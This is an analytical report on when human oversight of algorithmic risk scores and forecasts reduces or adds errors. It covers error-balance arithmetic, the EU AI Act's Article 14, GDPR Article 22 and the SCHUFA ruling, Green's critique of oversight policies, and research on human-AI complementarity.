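Agreement on a forecast is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement about a visible object, because people may all be making the same mistake, as Dressel and Farid's participants often seemed to do.

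Someone overseeing a forecasting system can still check for some errors, such as the wrong inputs in Allegheny County, even though they can't check the forecast itself.

When all four conditions are met, a person can catch an error but may still miss it. The tools in Wolfe's displays were visible, and two people looking carefully would probably have agreed on them. But people missed many of the tools when tools were rare.

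### When checking adds errors

A person who checks a system will correct some wrong outputs and spoil some right ones. Suppose that a share *e* of the system's outputs are wrong. The person catches and corrects a share *h* of these errors, and wrongly changes a share *f* of the correct outputs. Among all outputs, the shares are then:

- errors before checking: *e*
- errors corrected: *h* · *e*
- errors added: *f* · (1 − *e*)
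- errors after checking: *e* − *h* · *e* + *f* · (1 − *e*)

Checking therefore reduces the number of errors only if

*h* · *e* > *f* · (1 − *e*)

This restates Meehl's answer to the broken-leg objection: more than half of a person's changes to the forecasts must be right. The two examples below use invented figures and yes-or-no forecasts.

| | 1,000 picture labels | 100 forecasts |
|---|---|---|
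| Wrong before checking | 50 | 20 |
| Share of errors caught (*h*) | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Share of correct outputs changed (*f*) | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Errors corrected | 45 | 6 |
| Errors added | 19 | 20 |
| Wrong after checking | 24 | 34 |

The person checking the labels removes about half of the errors. The person checking the forecasts corrects six of the 20 errors but also changes a quarter of the correct forecasts, so the total rises to 34 errors. The checking would seem to work if someone looked only at the six corrected forecasts.

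Rearranging the inequality shows that checking helps when the error rate is above *f* / (*h* + *f*). We can estimate this threshold for some real tasks, shown below. For the first two rows, we assume that each of the two people who labelled ImageNet images in 2014 replaced the labels of GoogLeNet, that year's winning model, with their own. For the last two, we start from a hypothetical system that accepts every photograph or picture as genuine.

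| Person and task | *h* | *f* | Checking helps if the error rate is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ImageNet labeller | 71% | 3% | 4% |
| Second ImageNet labeller | 53% | 10% | 16% |
| Passport officers, live applicants | 86% | 6% | 7% |
| Participants judging everyday scenes | 63% | 20% | 24% |

GoogLeNet was wrong on about 7% of the first person's images and 6% of the second's. Using the first person's labels instead would have reduced the errors from about 102 to 76, while using the second person's would have raised them from 15 to 31. Both people had the same kind of pictures and the same evidence, so whether a perceptual check works can depend on who does it. Neither saw the model's labels, and a person who did might have caught more errors or accepted the model's wrong labels.

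The inequality counts every error equally, which is often wrong. If leaving an error in place does *a* units of harm, and spoiling a correct output does *b* units, checking is worthwhile when

*a* · *h* · *e* > *b* · *f* · (1 − *e*)

In the invented forecasting example, the person corrects 6 errors and adds 20, so the check does more good than harm only if each corrected error was at least 3.3 times as harmful as each added one. A bail judge might believe that a violent crime is that much worse than a needless detention, but somebody should decide this openly instead of leaving it to the person who reviews the scores.

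When fraud is rare, passport checks can wrongly reject many honest applicants for each fraud they stop. The 2015 study of candidate lists cites an estimate that 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent. Among 100,000 applications, officers who were as accurate as they were with the live applicants would stop 215 of the 250 frauds and wrongly reject about 5,985 honest people. That is worthwhile if accepting one fraud is at least 28 times as bad as wrongly rejecting one honest applicant, which is plausible if rejection only means a second, closer look. If officers caught only 60% of frauds because frauds are so rare, and still rejected as many honest applicants, accepting a fraud would have to be at least 40 times as bad.

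## Human oversight in law and what the evidence says it can do

Lawmakers in many countries require a person to review a system's outputs, usually without evidence that this person will correct more errors than they add. One of the most detailed requirements is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law with special rules for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for certain uses in education and law enforcement, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin.

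### Article 14 of the AI Act

The organisation that supplies a high-risk system (the provider) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as it stood in July 2026, lists five things that overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column below is an assessment based on the evidence so far and is not part of the law.

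| What the overseer must be able to do | Does it depend on recognising a wrong forecast? |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Not in a single case, because results from many cases can reveal a fault |
| Stay aware of automation bias | No, but awareness helps only someone who can tell when to distrust the output |
| Interpret the output correctly | No; it is enough to know, for example, that a 20% risk means about two in ten |
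| Disregard, override or reverse an output | Having the power does not, but using it to improve accuracy does |
| Intervene in the system or stop it | Not in a single case, but the overseer needs evidence of a wider failure |

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border control. A second person can help with a perceptual check like this. Suppose each person wrongly accepted 14% of false matches and wrongly rejected 6% of true ones, as the Sydney passport officers did. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept only about 2% of the false matches, but at least one would reject about 12% of the true ones. The same look-alikes would probably fool both people, so the gain would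 be smaller.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as education and law enforcement. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. For systems covered by EU product-safety laws, the date is now 2 August 2028. Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. If a dropout score counts as high-risk, a public school that adopts one in late 2026 and does not change its design significantly could use it for more than three years before Article 14 applied.

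Even then, it may be hard to tell who is complying. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), defining when oversight is "effective", or when an overseer has recognised automation bias, is an unsolved problem. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address how design and context cause this bias. For example, a provider can warn hotline workers not to trust a score too much, but the county decides how long they have for each call and whether they need a supervisor's approval to dismiss a flag.

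### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA case

Article 22 of an older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the exception is based on a contract or consent, people must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards. A recital, which helps courts interpret the GDPR, states that such decisions should not concern children.

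When a person reviews a score, Article 22 raises the question of how much that person must contribute before the decision is no longer solely automated. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted the article in December 2023, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

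The German court that referred the case saw a gap in the law. If the lender alone were treated as making the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it because it lacked the information. According to the law firm Michalsons, the CJEU ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court then had to decide whether a national exemption allowed the practice.

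So a person's formal control over the final decision is not always enough to avoid Article 22. But the ruling concerned contracts, and what counts as drawing strongly on a score is open to argument. The legal test is how much people rely on a score, regardless of how well they correct it. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city often overrode the algorithm, which is evidence that they decided for themselves, even though most of them did worse than the algorithm.

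### Discretion in American policies

American agencies and courts have often answered concerns about risk scores by pointing to the discretion of the people who use them. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, quotes Allegheny County's statement that supervisors have "full discretion over call screening decisions". The county also said that its tool had few, if any, unintended adverse effects, because workers were willing to use their own discretion. The statement about supervisors concerns only their authority, while the claim about adverse effects assumes that workers can recognise at least some of the tool's mistakes and will not add many of their own. New Jersey's courts also say that the Public Safety Assessment, the score tested in Dane County, does not replace judicial discretion.

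### Green's objections

Green, who also ran the experiment on re-arrest with Chen, collected 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on the oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues first that the evidence does not support these policies. In the studies he reviews, people often follow wrong advice, reject good advice, and override scores in ways that make results worse. Some proposed remedies can make oversight worse. Explanations sometimes lead people to trust wrong recommendations more, and one study found that people who could see how a model worked were worse at detecting its errors. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it.

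He also describes people failing at tasks where the evidence was visible. Police in London judged a face-recognition system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. Police in Detroit arrested a man because of a clearly wrong match. The police chief and the companies that made the system blamed the police investigation.

Green's second objection is that oversight rules make people more willing to accept faulty systems while shifting the blame to frontline staff. Detroit's police leaders had chosen the technology, but the detective and his commanding officer faced discipline. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, since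 a score can improve sentences only if it changes some of them.

Requiring frequent overrides would not solve the problem. Green cites European guidance under which decisions may count as solely automated if people agree with a system too often. Suppose a system makes 100 yes-or-no forecasts and gets 80 right. A reviewer with no special insight changes ten of them at random to look independent. On average, this corrects two mistakes and spoils eight correct forecasts, so errors rise from 20 to 26.

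Later evidence from the mid-Atlantic city supports Green's first objection, at least for overrides of forecasts. Some of his own evidence is less direct. He notes that American judges often reject recommendations to release people, which raises detention rates, but this may show only that the judges are stricter than the people who designed the recommendations. He also acknowledges the Allegheny study as an exception, and the first Colorado trial has since given some evidence of gains. His second objection doesn't depend entirely on the first, because if a city should not use face recognition on its residents at all, checking the matches better would not make it acceptable.

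### Proving that oversight works

Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm in writing before they use it in high-stakes decisions. Agencies would first rule out uses that violate basic rights. They would then consider how much the decision requires individual discretion and whether the algorithm is trustworthy, meaning that it is transparent, predicts a valid target variable, and has passed tests strict enough for the stakes.

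| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides most or all cases | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if rigorous research shows a benefit |
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

If the agency wanted people and the algorithm to work together, it would have to test the combination, first with lay people and then with professionals. Green assumes by default that oversight doesn't work unless the agency shows that it does. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report. He gives the example of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

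It is reasonable to expect an agency that relies on human oversight to test it, but laboratory tests could be misleading. A written exercise leaves out what a caller tells a hotline worker or what a caseworker already knows about a family, so it would miss much of what people might add to a score. An agency could then reject a useful combination of human judgement and the score. Some effects also appear only in outcomes, such as the hospital visits in the first Colorado trial. A small randomised trial in the agency before full adoption would be a better test where feasible.

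### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reply that critics should not dismiss oversight before they have defined when it is effective. They consider the evidence mixed and cite the Allegheny study as a case where people caught errors. In their view, overseers are effective if they meet four conditions:

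- **Causal power:** they can change the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the risk and about what would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** they can choose an action, carry it out, and keep their attention on the task.
- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other interests.

These conditions help explain several of the earlier results. The Allegheny workers could override a score and look up the family's true record, so they had power and knowledge. People who miss rare targets because their minds wander lack self-control in this sense. Judges who detain more high-risk defendants just before an election may have the wrong intentions, if they are protecting themselves. Sterz and colleagues warn that accountability can also give overseers the wrong intentions. An overseer who must write a report after every override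 may leave a known mistake uncorrected.

A bail judge usually has enough power to override a score, but epistemic access is harder to get. Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge for the overseer's purpose. Most judges probably don't know enough to pick out which of the defendants with a 20% risk will miss court, and training can't tell them about later events, such as a missed bus, that will keep a defendant away. For this task, the four conditions support Green's conclusion more than they rebut it. Applying the framework can suggest why an overseer failed, but can't show in advance that one will succeed.

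It also supports Green's complaint about blame. Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. By that definition, a hotline worker who could not have known that a forecast was wrong is not morally responsible for leaving it in place, though the managers who gave her the task might be.

One of the designs that Sterz and colleagues describe limits what the person has to decide. The system gives a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system decides, and otherwise a person chooses from the set. This has improved accuracy in some tasks. It might help someone identify a dog's breed from five possibilities, but it is less useful for bail, because a set that contains both "will appear" and "will miss court" leaves the judge with the same choice as before.

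### When people and AI do better together

An overseer who improves a system's accuracy should get better results with it than it would get alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combinations tended to gain when people were better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. They lost accuracy in decision tasks and did significantly better in tasks that involved creating something.

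This is discouraging for risk scores, because agencies often adopt them to forecast better than their staff do. But the meta-analysis compares people using AI with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, so a loss does not mean that the AI made people worse. In Green and Chen's study, for example, the risk score helped people, but they still did worse than the score alone. The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they do not cover the newest systems.

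### Checking inputs

Overseers have several different jobs, and an average over whole tasks can hide differences between them. They can probably do best at checking inputs, such as the counts of earlier reports that were wrong in Allegheny County. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14's list requires overseers to interpret a system's output but doesn't mention its input. The GDPR does require personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date.

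A clerk could confirm the input facts before the system calculates the score, which would prevent the score from influencing what the clerk looks for. Sterz and colleagues describe this risk for people who see an output before they have thought about the case, and suggest that people could form their own view first. The Douglas County teams did this, but then mostly defended their first decisions.

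### Finding cases where a person adds information

The second job is to supply facts that the model lacks. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, developed a way to identify where people can do this. Suppose a doctor sees many pairs of patients, where the two patients in each pair have identical X-rays but only one is ill. If she picks out the ill patient more often than chance, she must have information that the X-rays do not contain. Since identical X-rays hardly ever occur, Alur and colleagues look for groups of cases that models cannot tell apart.

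1. Choose a class of models that would be practical for the task, such as small decision trees.
2. Divide the cases into groups within which no model in that class has much predictive power. If *Y* is the outcome and *f*(*X*) is a model's forecast from the recorded facts *X*, the covariance of *f*(*X*) and *Y* within the group must be between −*α* and *α* for every model in the class, where *α* is a small number. (Covariance measures how far two quantities vary together.)
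3. Within each group, use past cases to fit a simple regression that predicts the outcome from the person's forecast.
4. For a new case, find its group and put the person's forecast into that group's regression.

If the person's forecasts have no linear relation to the outcomes in some group, the regression gives them no weight there. Otherwise they improve accuracy by a guaranteed amount. Within each group,

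error using the person's forecast + 4 × (covariance of forecast and outcome)² ≤ error of any model in the class + 2*α*

where error means average squared error.

In the earlier example, a judge notices something about 20 of 100 defendants with identical files and flags them. Eight of the 20 miss court, as do 12 of the other 80. A model that uses only the files can do no better than forecast 20% for everyone, which gives an average squared error of 0.160. The judge's flags have a covariance of 0.04 with the outcomes, so the method is guaranteed to reduce the error by at least 0.0064. The regression would forecast 40% for the people flagged and 15% for the rest, reducing the error to 0.150.

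Alur and colleagues tested the method on 500 chest X-rays, using eight leading models from a public competition. Three radiologists and the models were about equally accurate overall at detecting atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. But in a group of 148 patients (29.6%), every model predicted atelectasis, and the radiologists could identify some of the patients who did not have it. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 had the condition and 42 did not, which gives the following counts.

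| Who decides for these 148 patients | Healthy patients cleared (of 42) | Ill patients missed (of 106) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the eight models | 0 | 0 | 42 |
| Radiologist 1 | 18 | 17 | 41 |
| Radiologist 2 | 20 | 29 | 51 |
| Radiologist 3 | 8 | 7 | 41 |

The radiologists had information that the models' yes-or-no answers lacked, yet letting them overrule the models would hardly have reduced the number of errors, and in one case would have increased it. Patients in this group had a 72% chance of a collapsed lung overall, and those whom Radiologist 1 cleared still had a 49% chance. Her or his clearance was therefore a good reason to order another test, but not to send the patient home.

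The correct diagnosis in this experiment was the majority view of five other radiologists, which may have favoured the human readers. But the human readers saw only the X-ray, and a doctor who could also examine the patient might add more. Alur and colleagues found similar results for two of the four other conditions they examined and had too few cases to be sure about the remaining two.

In a second test, people looked at photographs of groups who had just tried to solve an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. A model using 33 facts about each photograph was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best set of human participants. But among groups that the model rated about equally likely to succeed, people's guesses were still related to the outcome. A person can therefore be less accurate than a model overall and still have useful information that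 the model's predictions leave out.

The method would be harder to use in a bail court. It needs known outcomes, which are missing for defendants in jail, and it assumes that new cases resemble old ones. Alur and colleagues also limit their analysis to forecasts that do not affect the outcome, but a high risk score can lead to an investigation or detention that changes the outcome. The method also does not solve the problem of broken legs, which are too rare for a regression to learn how much weight to give the judge's warning.

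### Judging the target variable

An overseer might also notice that a score predicts the wrong thing, such as foster care within two years when the caller is worried about the child's safety that evening. But people may find it hard to limit a score's influence on their decisions. Green cites experiments on simulated bail and sentencing decisions in which judges, law students and lay people gave more weight to risk, relative to other considerations, when they saw a risk assessment.

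Using foster care as a stand-in for harm in general is a choice about the whole system. It makes more sense for an agency to decide whether this is acceptable before it adopts the score, as Green proposes, than for each worker to decide again during every call.

### Hearing appeals

People who are scored often know facts that are missing from the model's data and that the overseer doesn't know, such as that a record belongs to somebody else or that a debt has been paid. They can use this knowledge only if they can see both the score and the facts behind it, which neither SCHUFA nor Allegheny County allowed.

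Green objects that a right to human review puts the burden on people already harmed by a decision, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to use it. A review can also be slow. Appeals may correct some needless detentions, but they will not reveal missed risks, because a defendant whom a judge wrongly releases has no reason to appeal. The studies of hotlines and bail courts did not measure how often appeals corrected a mistake, so the main reasons to allow them are fairness and access to facts that officials lack.

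### Auditing many cases

Auditors can find errors that nobody could see in a single case, as researchers did with Wisconsin's dropout scores. Green also wants agencies that adopt a score to keep monitoring how staff use it, because judges' use of scores can change over time. He suggests tracking overrides to check for racial disparities.

An audit can also test the overseer by checking whether more than half of a judge's changes to yes-or-no forecasts are right. If 60% are right, the audit needs about 100 changes with known outcomes for that rate to be two standard errors above one half. Because a court learns whether defendants would appear only if they are released (the selective labels problem), an audit of overrides alone could assess only the extra releases. To assess the extra detentions, a court would need to compare strict and lenient judges or run an experiment.

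### Stopping the system

Overriding bad scores one at a time, as workers in Allegheny County have done, may protect those families without correcting the fault that produced the scores. Sterz and colleagues suggest that an overseer of a university admissions system should be able to disregard its output and also report possible problems to the provider. Someone must collect these reports and have the authority to act on them.

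Article 14 requires, where appropriate, a stop button or similar procedure that halts a system "in a safe state". The meaning is fairly clear for a factory robot about to injure someone, but less clear for a court's risk score. A court that switches off the score must still decide whom to release that day, and its judges may forecast less accurately without it. The court should decide in advance what evidence would justify switching off the score and how judges would make decisions afterwards.
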